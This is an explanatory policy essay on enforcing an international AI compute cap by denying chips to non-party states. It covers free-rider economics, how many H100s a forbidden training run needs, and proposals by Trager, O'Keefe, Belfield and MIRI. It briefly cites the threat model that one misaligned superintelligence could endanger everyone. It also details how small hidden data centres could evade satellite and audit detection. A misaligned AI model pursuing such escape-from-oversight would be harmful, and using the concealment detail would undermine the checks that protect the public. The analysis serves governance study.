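# Denying AI Chips to States Outside a Compute Cap

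## What a compute cap is and how states outside it can free-ride

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The total for a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast each one works and how long the run lasts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

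A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. FLOP is a practical measure for the limit because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a regulator can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, whereas a model's capabilities are often discovered only after training or even after release. Belfield explains that this is why governments had begun by 2024 to give extra scrutiny to models trained above a threshold, typically 10²⁶ FLOP.

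A cap would forbid such runs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4 exceeded the upper threshold twentyfold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that two smaller models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, exceeded it by a factor of four or five. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods) lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The draft therefore lets the parties change the thresholds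 and also restricts some research.

No international compute cap was in force at the end of November 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits in November, but they would bind companies, not states (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

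If states did agree on a cap, some would probably stay out. The usual answer to these non-parties is supply denial, in which member states refuse to let them buy AI chips or chipmaking tools, or rent AI chips in data centres elsewhere. An AI chip here means a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100.

Denial looks feasible because so few firms make these chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), produces almost all of them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, it does so in only a couple of plants. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that share its package, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate that market. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light.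 Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns; older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser ones. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

### Free-riding on other states' restraint

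In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) uses "free-rider" to mean a party that receives the benefits of a public good without contributing to its costs. Under a compute cap, the public good is whatever safety the members gain by training smaller models. Non-parties share that safety without contributing to it. They can also train above the cap, and their firms can undercut competitors in member states that bear the cost of inspections. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds some less obvious harms: researchers may move to non-parties, members may secretly place forbidden projects there, and each additional non-party increases what members must spend on monitoring.

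The economist Nordhaus calculated how far voluntary restraint falls short when each state considers only the harm to itself. In his simplest climate model, ten countries of equal size that act alone each set a carbon price at 10 per cent of the efficient level, because each suffers only a tenth of the damage it causes. Voluntary agreements help little. As more countries join a coalition, it requires more of each member and the temptation to leave grows, so the only stable coalitions in the model have two or three members. The ten countries end up in five pairs, with a carbon price at a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. His solution is an external penalty, imposed through another relationship that the state values for its own sake, such as trade.

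The climate analogy breaks down over how much harm one outsider can do. A country that stays out of a climate treaty adds its own emissions to the total, but the cuts that others make still count. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a single incautious project outside a compute cap could cancel the restraint of every member, because one misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone. If that is right, a cap that covers nine tenths of the world's chips may deliver far less than nine tenths of the benefit. The premise is contested, and a government that wants a cap for milder reasons, such as slowing labour-market disruption, could tolerate a few outsiders. How much leakage a cap can accept therefore depends heavily on why its members want it.

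### When joining pays

A small model shows what supply denial has to achieve. Let V be the value to a state of open chip supply, R the cost to it of obeying the cap, and p the share of V that it obtains as a non-party despite denial, whether through smuggling, rented chips or substitutes. A member receives V and pays R. A non-party receives pV and pays nothing. Both enjoy the safety that other states' restraint provides, so that benefit cancels out (strictly, this holds only if the state is too small for its own decision to change the overall risk). Joining pays when V − R is greater than pV, or

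(1 − p)V > R.

Suppose V = 15 and R = 10, so membership is worth 5. A non-party that still obtains a fifth of the value gets 3 and would do better to join, but if it obtains half, it gets 7.5 and would do better to stay out. The break-even share is p = 1/3, so denial has to keep leakage below a third.

Members can also lower R by loosening the cap. If R falls to 4, a state does better by joining at any leakage below 73 per cent. This is tempting for negotiators, but Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that parties who face penalties may weaken the agreement so that nobody has to impose them. He argues that a treaty must secure participation, compliance and a substantial change in behaviour together, and that efforts to secure one tend to shift free-riding to another. A compute cap loose enough for every state to sign would be easy to enforce but would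 restrain very little.

The model treats p as fixed, although a state may build chip factories during years of denial. It also leaves out the chips a state already owns, and it assumes that the state trusts members to resume supply after it signs.

Its most serious omission is the state that wants to exceed the cap to reach superintelligence first. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a government that dashes for superintelligence because it thinks it can get there before others stop it. Let Z be the value such a state would give up by joining, on top of the ordinary costs in R. If it has enough chips to succeed, it will join only if (1 − p)V exceeds R + Z. With the same numbers as before, any Z above 5 outweighs the loss of the entire open supply, so even perfect denial from that day on would not persuade a state whose existing stock or own factories were enough for the attempt.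 If the state cannot gather enough chips, Z drops out and the original condition applies again.

### Pressure and prevention

Supply denial can therefore serve two aims. Denial as pressure is meant to make joining more attractive than staying out, and it can succeed even if a fair number of chips still leak, as the example with a break-even point of one third shows. Denial as prevention is meant to make a non-party physically unable to exceed the cap, whatever its government wants.

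Chip denial can leak little enough to make joining the cap worthwhile and still let through enough chips to break it. Suppose a state would buy a million AI chips in an open market, a developer would need 50,000 to break the cap, and denial stops 90% of the chips. (These figures are invented, and the true number needed depends on the height of the cap.) If value is roughly proportional to chips, p is 0.1, far below one third, so the state is better off joining. But 100,000 chips still arrive, twice what the forbidden run needs. Prevention therefore depends on how many chips one developer can bring together and for how long, rather than on the percentage stopped, because a smaller stock can complete the same run over more months.

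The two aims also differ in timing. Pressure works best as a threat. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation, in which case nobody actually restricts trade in equilibrium. Members who want prevention must limit sales before a state refuses to join, because chips it has already bought will remain in its data centres, and they must keep limiting sales for as long as it stays out. It helps them a little that chips wear out and become obsolete, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, so a stock that nobody replenishes shrinks.

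### The supplier's temptation to sell

This section has so far treated the members as a single actor. In practice, several governments share responsibility for a denial policy, and each has companies that would like to export. This creates a second free-rider problem, among the suppliers, because each gains if the others refuse to sell but can profit by selling anyway.

Suppose a non-party's forbidden training run would do 4 units of harm to each of three supplier states, and one of them can sell it the chips at a profit of 6. The seller gains 2, while the three together lose 6. If the seller believes another supplier will sell anyway, it has even less reason to refuse, because the harm will happen regardless and refusing would only forfeit the profit. The non-party will also pay more as other sellers withdraw, so breaking the denial is most profitable when it is nearly complete.

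Economists have studied which punishments states will carry out against outsiders, and the results are not very encouraging for chip denial. According to Nordhaus, one condition for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. He favours a uniform tariff on everything the club imports from non-members. Within limits, a tariff benefits the countries that levy it, and it need not be large. By his calculations, if the United States alone stayed out of the club, a 2 per cent tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, compared with roughly $16 billion of extra damage that its absence would cause to others. He contrasts this with sanctions that "penalize the penalizer", such as European measures that target Russian energy companies but raise energy prices in Europe. Refusing to export chips is a sanction of this kind, because the supplier gives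 up revenue.

Barrett adds that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, whose parties could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price for every country that buys permits, so those countries might well refuse to do it. This problem is worse for a policy meant to keep chips from states outside the cap than for one meant only to pressure them, because stopping nearly every chip requires suppliers to give up nearly every sale, including the last and highest-priced ones.

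Still, threats against outsiders have worked where members had their own reason to carry them out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, bans trade with non-parties in the substances it controls. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because members would themselves gain from the ban, which kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. For chips, the equivalent reason would be fear of what the non-party might train. In the example above, a supplier that expects to lose 8 from a forbidden run will not sell for a profit of 6. Refusing a sale also costs a company much less in a shortage than in a glut, because it can sell the same chip to another buyer. Belfield noted in 2024 that the best AI chips were in short supply.

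Concentration also helps, because no rival can replace ASML's EUV machines if the Dutch government blocks their export. Denial at that step depends only on whether that government holds firm under pressure from its allies and ASML's customers. Memory is harder to deny, with three large suppliers in two countries. For such cases, Barrett's 1997 paper suggests a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once enough states have joined. With such a clause, no chip supplier would have to stop selling until the others had also bound themselves to stop. Suppliers would no longer fear being the only one to refuse, but the clause would not prevent one from signing and later cheating.

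An embargo can also fail to persuade. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated a threat to embargo countries that stayed out of a climate agreement. Depending on how much the countries differed, the threat stabilised the agreement or was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Their model concerns trade and fuel demand, so its parameters do not apply to chips, but differences between states matter here too, because V, R and p will differ enormously between a small importer and a large industrial power. Barrett also raises the issue of legitimacy, asking who has the right to decide what a country owes and how harshly others may punish it. He expects blunt restrictions in support of an unfair agreement to provoke retaliation.

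### Three kinds of non-party

Most states would be importers, which make no AI chips and get them all from abroad. For an importer, p consists of what it can smuggle in, what it can rent, and the use of its existing stock. Both aims of denial are most plausible against these states. An importer that stays out loses most of V, and if the members control sales and rentals tightly enough, it may never assemble the chips for a run above the cap.

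A second group of states resells chips or hosts them for others. A trading hub or a country full of foreign-owned data centres may not want to train a large model itself, but its chips can be resold abroad or used remotely, so selling to this state can amount to selling to its customers. Specialists call it diversion when a lawfully sold chip moves to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. Pressure ought to work well on an intermediary, because its whole business depends on continued supply. But obeying the cap would cost it the trade with states under denial, and the margins on that trade grow as denial tightens. In the model, its R rises just when p falls for everyone else.

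The hardest case is a state with its own chip industry, because an export ban on finished chips cannot lower p below the level that domestic production sustains. Members would also have to withhold lithography machines, memory and other inputs, and accept that a ban on foreign chips gives the state's own manufacturers a captive market. China is the obvious example. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could obtain under licence while China built its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent, who had a policy to defend, thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind".

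Scher and colleagues avoid this case by making China a founder of the agreement alongside the United States. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise claims that an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, but only if China, the United States and their close allies all join. Without China, the coalition would lose a member and face the non-party best placed to supply other outsiders.

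## How many AI chips it takes to exceed a cap

The number of chips a developer needs for a forbidden training run depends on the height of the cap, the speed of each chip and the length of the run:

chips needed = cap in FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

The formula counts useful FLOP because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Engineers call the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training its utilisation. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate an Nvidia H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". That gives about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second.

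At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 performs 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 116 of them. A developer that uses 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation gets only about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each chip, so it needs roughly 2.5 times as many. The last column of the table uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

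| Cap (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days, 8-bit at 50% | H100s for 100 days, 16-bit at 40% | Price of the chips in the 8-bit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 293 | $3.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 2,930 | $36 million |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 29,300 | $360 million |
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 293,000 | $3.6 billion |

These numbers are for a single run that succeeds on the first attempt. A developer would also want chips for experiments and spares to replace chips that fail, but a developer willing to take longer can use fewer. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, which they consider somewhat impractical but not impossible.

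### A low cap tolerates almost no leakage

Proposed caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify a limit above which training would be illegal. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

The invented state discussed earlier would buy a million chips in an open market, and still obtains 100,000 when denial stops 90 per cent of them. If these are H100s, the state needs 116 days to exceed a cap of 10²⁷, 28 hours to exceed 10²⁵, and less than three hours to exceed 10²⁴. To prevent it from exceeding the cap in a 100-day run, members would have to stop about 88 per cent of the chips under the highest cap and 99.99 per cent under the lowest, a rate no customs service achieves for goods that fit in a suitcase.

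These numbers matter much less if the purpose of denial is to pressure a state into joining. The state in the example has lost nine tenths of its supply whatever the cap, and that loss might persuade it to join. With a high cap, it would also give up less by joining, though the cap would restrain less.

### Chips already owned

Export denial limits the flow of new chips but does not remove existing ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Less than 1 per cent of that total would be enough for a 100-day run at 10²⁷ FLOP.

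Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are answering the objection that tracking down old chips is pointless because new production will soon dwarf them. Under the formula, the 116,000 chips a state had bought before the cap would still complete the run in 100 days if world production grew tenfold, even though they would be a much smaller share of the stock.

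China shows how much a state may already hold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, roughly a third of its total compute, which implies a stock of around two million. About 6 per cent of that would suffice for a 100-day run at 10²⁷, provided the developer could bring the chips together in one network. (The comparison is approximate. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed and the draft treaty by their 16-bit speed, so the two can rate the same chip differently.)

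A stock of chips that nobody replenishes shrinks slowly compared with the time a run takes. Suppose a state owns 500,000 H100s when sales stop and loses a fifth of the remainder every year. Its stock would take about six and a half years to fall below 116,000, and after 37 years it would still have enough chips to exceed a cap of 10²⁴. Members who want prevention therefore cannot stop selling and wait, unless the cap is high or the state starts with very few chips.

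### Algorithmic progress

Exceeding a fixed cap, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, takes the same number of chips however good the training algorithm is. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability, so a state could obey the cap and still train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

How quickly this happens is disputed. The older standard estimate, which Scher and colleagues use in their treaty, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 paper on models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two similar estimates. In 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues derived about 3× from the falling price of using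 AI models.

Two analyses from December 2025 found faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's score C to its training compute F with the equation

C = k log F + b,

where k is the benefit from additional compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe, and obtained an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which depends on just twelve models, and the plausible range runs from 1× (no progress at all) to 50×. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best algorithms at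 each date, they got about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

The other analysis, by a researcher at MIRI, used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, he found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16× a year across these lines, and by a weighted average of about 60×. His overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

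The method is sensitive to outliers. One of the lines fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, partly because it began with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute and was matched about a week later by a model that used far less. A critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that Grok 3 and one other model accounted for the whole result. When the author removed both, the average dropped to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and newer models do more computing when they answer a question, which makes progress look faster in comparisons based on training compute alone. Even so, the critic agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

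The table shows what the competing rates would mean for a capability that, when the cap enters into force, takes 10²⁷ FLOP, or 116,000 H100s running for 100 days.

| Annual fall in compute needed | H100s after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 38,600 | 12,900 | 4,290 |
| 6× | 19,300 | 3,220 | 536 |
| 16× | 7,230 | 452 | 28 |
| 60× | 1,930 | 32 | 1 |

The bottom right-hand corner deserves little trust, because nobody has evidence that progress at 60× could continue for three years. The MIRI estimate also concerns catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone has already achieved. The pace at the frontier matters more for a cap meant to prevent capabilities that no model yet has, and that pace may well be slower.

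A cap might itself slow progress. Developers often use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, so some of the measured gains depend on large models that a cap would forbid. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that progress runs at 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, and adds that some innovations save more compute at larger scales. It cites an experiment in which the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the historical trend came from scaling up such innovations, progress should slow once everyone stays below a limit. This is speculative, and non-parties would remain free to train the larger models.

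Even the lowest of the usual estimates of efficiency gains is a problem for supply denial. If the state that loses a fifth of its chips each year makes its methods three times as efficient, its remaining chips can do 2.4 times as much as the full stock could a year earlier. Members can lower the cap to restore its purpose, but this moves them up the first table, towards caps that a few hundred chips can exceed.

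### Which controls fail first as the cap falls

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask which parts of enforcement would stop working as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They divide enforcement into three tasks: inspectors must prevent violations at the data centres they already monitor, suppliers must ensure that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, and somebody must find the chips hidden elsewhere. They conclude that the first two tasks remain feasible as the cap falls, but that finding hidden chips does not.

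The argument that small data centres can be hidden is convincing, as far as public evidence goes. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a small building. A data centre with a tenth of that capacity needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, and a government that wants to hide a data centre can generate its own power.

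Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single analysis. A program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible with deliberate concealment.

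The formula and the satellite limit together give a rough lower bound on the caps that outsiders can verify by satellite. A facility of 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷, which leaves time for an informer or a spy to notice it. It would take 116 days to exceed a cap of 10²⁶, 12 days for 10²⁵ and 28 hours for 10²⁴. A data centre too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore exceed any cap below about 10²⁶ within about four months.

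Sales records are the other way to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner, a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for eight simultaneous 100-day runs at 10²⁷.

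The figure of one million is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a large factor. The paper's "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's five million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the holdings of "other" owners by around a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). If the paper's figures predate that correction, the remainder of 3.36 million is too high by almost a third.

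Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic that members could keep control of new chips at any cap, which is the claim that matters most for supply denial. They call this solution "in principle threshold-agnostic". Members would track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, presume that any transfer outside the agreement is forbidden, and halt production at plants they cannot monitor. In the worst case, they could stop making AI chips altogether, since so few plants can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that theft in transit becomes more useful when a violation takes fewer chips, and that small secret factories may become feasible at very low caps.

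The claim depends heavily on legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which the paper sets aside to analyse only technical feasibility. The paper says these objections "may bind earlier than technical limits", and for a denial policy they almost certainly would. Halting chip production completely would be technically simple, but chipmakers would lose their main business and members would lose the chips they want for permitted uses. Tracking chips would require customs officers, courts and companies in dozens of countries to cooperate for years, including in some countries whose firms profit from ignoring violations.

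If any chips leak, the height of the cap matters again. Suppose members track 20 million H100s and lose only one in ten thousand. The missing 2,000 chips would take almost 16 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but 58 days for one of 10²⁵ and six days for one of 10²⁴. Actual controls have leaked far more than that. The low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is two and a half times what a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. The United States had no tracking system like the one Koopmanschap and Barten describe, so this does not refute their technical claim. But their system would have to leak thousands of times fewer chips than the existing controls to protect a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

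## Proposals that make chip supply depend on joining

Members that can track every chip still need a rule about who may buy one. Four proposals from 2023 to 2025 would make permission to buy depend on membership of an agreement or on approved national rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, and whose members would restrict trade with uncertified ones. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies that would share the benefits of AI with members and withhold hardware from states that reject its safety rules. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China jointly in charge.

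Only the MIRI draft contains a compute cap. The other three require states to regulate AI developers, but each could add a cap to its conditions without changing how it denies chips.

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies | Certified states, perhaps a few major players at first | The United States and its allies | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Members, under rules set by the United States and China |
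| Who goes without | Uncertified states | Non-members and expelled members | States that fail an international compliance test | Non-members |
| What suppliers withhold | Possibly specialised chips and other AI inputs | Chips and chipmaking tools, later perhaps cloud computing and trained models | Large quantities of the best AI chips, and the tools to make them | AI chips and tools, plus other advanced chips unless authorised |
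| How a state regains supply | It adopts and enforces the standards | It accepts the coalition's three commitments | It comes into compliance and the suppliers reassess it | It joins, declares its chips and admits inspectors |
| China | Could apparently qualify like any other state | Outside at first, with later entry left open | Probably outside | Founding member with a veto |

### Which states may buy

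Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects. A state would fail certification if its rules for civilian AI fell short of the shared standards or it did not enforce them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes two trade penalties. Members would commit to ban imports of goods that integrate AI systems from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also commit to ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions.

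The import ban is the firmer half of the plan, which makes sense if the aim is pressure. Refusing imports usually costs members less than refusing to sell, for much the same reason that Nordhaus prefers tariffs. But an import ban would not affect a state that trains a large model for its own use and sells no AI products abroad. It would also be hard to administer, because customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a product, such as a pump, whether an AI system helped design it.

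Trager and colleagues' more useful idea for chip supply is to allow both bans to become conditions of certification. A member that sold chips to an outsider would then risk losing its certification, and with it some of its export markets and its own chip imports. The supplier in the earlier example gained 2 from a forbidden sale, so it would refuse if losing certification cost it more than 2. If it expected a rival to sell anyway, the loss would have to exceed its full profit of 6. This assumes that the other members would decertify a supplier they depend on, which is hard to imagine for the Netherlands while ASML is the only source of EUV machines.

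The proposal would also leave a large gap in a compute cap. Trager and colleagues exclude AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect those to need separate rules. A certified state could therefore import chips freely and train above the cap in a defence laboratory.

O'Keefe would admit most states that commit to regulating the most capable AI systems developed or deployed on their territory, sharing the benefits of AI, and helping to keep dangerous systems from non-members. Export controls would begin with chips and their inputs. They could later extend to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of risky models (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to copy a model). O'Keefe intends the controls more to reduce the chance that non-members can build, buy or steal such models than to pressure them to join.

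A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and software. O'Keefe would rely on inspections by the coalition's own experts, on members' reviews of each other, and on the intelligence services of the most powerful members. He expects the smaller suppliers to want procedures that keep the powerful ones from acting alone. He also concedes that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies and even less willing to regulate AI projects of their own.

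### Belfield's four phases

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only after it had met safeguards drawn up by an International AI Agency, which he also proposes. He wants to leave the rest of the chip trade alone. He and his co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. Exempting small purchases is sensible if the concern is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but it would be a loophole under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 116 H100s can exceed that in 100 days.

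Belfield would reach the agreement in four phases.

1. **Registry.** Manufacturers give each chip a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. Six companies could start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. **Chain of custody.** If a chip disappears, responsibility falls on its last recorded holder, which gives each company a reason to vet its customers. Auditors check suppliers and data centres at random.
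3. **Hardware features.** Suppliers build in controls that can verify a chip's location, limit its connections to other chips or stop it from working without permission.
4. **Denial.** Members withhold state-of-the-art chips from states that do not take part in the agency's regime.

Belfield expects random audits to be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that a sample would include some of the missing ones. Whether he is right depends on the cap. Suppose a registry lists a million H100s and auditors check 100 of them at random. If 116,000 are missing, enough for a 100-day run at 10²⁷ FLOP, the auditors will almost certainly notice. If only 116 are missing, enough for a 100-day run at 10²⁴ FLOP, they have about a 1 per cent chance of noticing. They would have to check about 6,000 chips to have an even chance.

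The hardware in phase three matters most for chips that suppliers have already delivered. To verify a location, a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a prompt answer proves that the chip is nearby, whereas a late one may only mean a slow network. (Belfield puts the delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds. If the chip is 8,000 kilometres away, light alone needs about 53 milliseconds for the round trip.)

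Remote enforcement would go further, because chips would slow down or stop unless their certificates were regularly renewed. If this worked, members could switch off chips that a state had bought before leaving the agreement, which ordinary export denial cannot do. It would not affect chips made before the feature existed. O'Keefe warns that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced opponent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress by 2025. The estimate assumes an opponent that would suffer major consequences if caught tampering, but a state that has openly rejected the cap may have much less to fear.

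Phase four comes late for a coalition that wants prevention. Until then, existing export controls determine who can buy chips, so a state not subject to them can keep stockpiling while the registry and hardware are being developed. Belfield accepts that his proposed institutions may take years or decades to build.

Belfield also expects resentment, because the agreement would divide states into those that may hold large numbers of chips and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as big importers that could object. Denial would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute. In 2024 he thought that diversion was too small to matter. That judgement no longer looks right, given Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute.

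### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI requires members to get authorisation from the treaty's Coalition Technical Body before they sell or transfer AI chips or chipmaking tools. The agency also tracks each transfer. The rules vary with the goods and the buyer.

| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Tools for making AI chips | The United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
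| Other advanced chips and the tools for making them | No restriction under Article VI | Only with the agency's authorisation |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows a reason to grant it. Because exceptions are possible, companies that want to sell would focus on winning them.

The draft in the last row of the table defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or anything more advanced, which, read literally, includes the main processor of an ordinary smartphone. Scher and colleagues chose a wide definition because no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, and owners can sometimes adapt other hardware for AI. Threatening a state's supply of everyday electronics would add a lot of pressure to join. But the wide definition would also create an enormous number of licence applications for chips that pose no danger,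 whereas Belfield tries to leave more than 99 per cent of high-end chips unaffected.

Chipmaking tools face stricter rules than chips, even between members, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can make chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. The treaty's Executive Council must therefore approve each transfer of tools unanimously, after assessing the risk that the buyer will divert them or leave the treaty. The council may also limit the world's annual production of AI chips to stop members from stockpiling them before withdrawing.

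The Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China. The rule covers transfers within member states as well as between them, so an American factory would need China's consent to take delivery of a lithography machine, and a factory in Shanghai would need American consent. Neither government is likely to accept this quickly.

Taiwan produces almost all AI chips but might not be able to sign the treaty. If it counted as an outsider, Article VI would create a presumption against selling TSMC the tools it needs. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

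To regain supply under the MIRI draft, a state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. It would also have to update a register of those chips at least every 90 days, accept continuous checks on how it used them, and ban some AI research. These requirements make R in the earlier model much higher than in the other three proposals, so chip denial has to be tighter.

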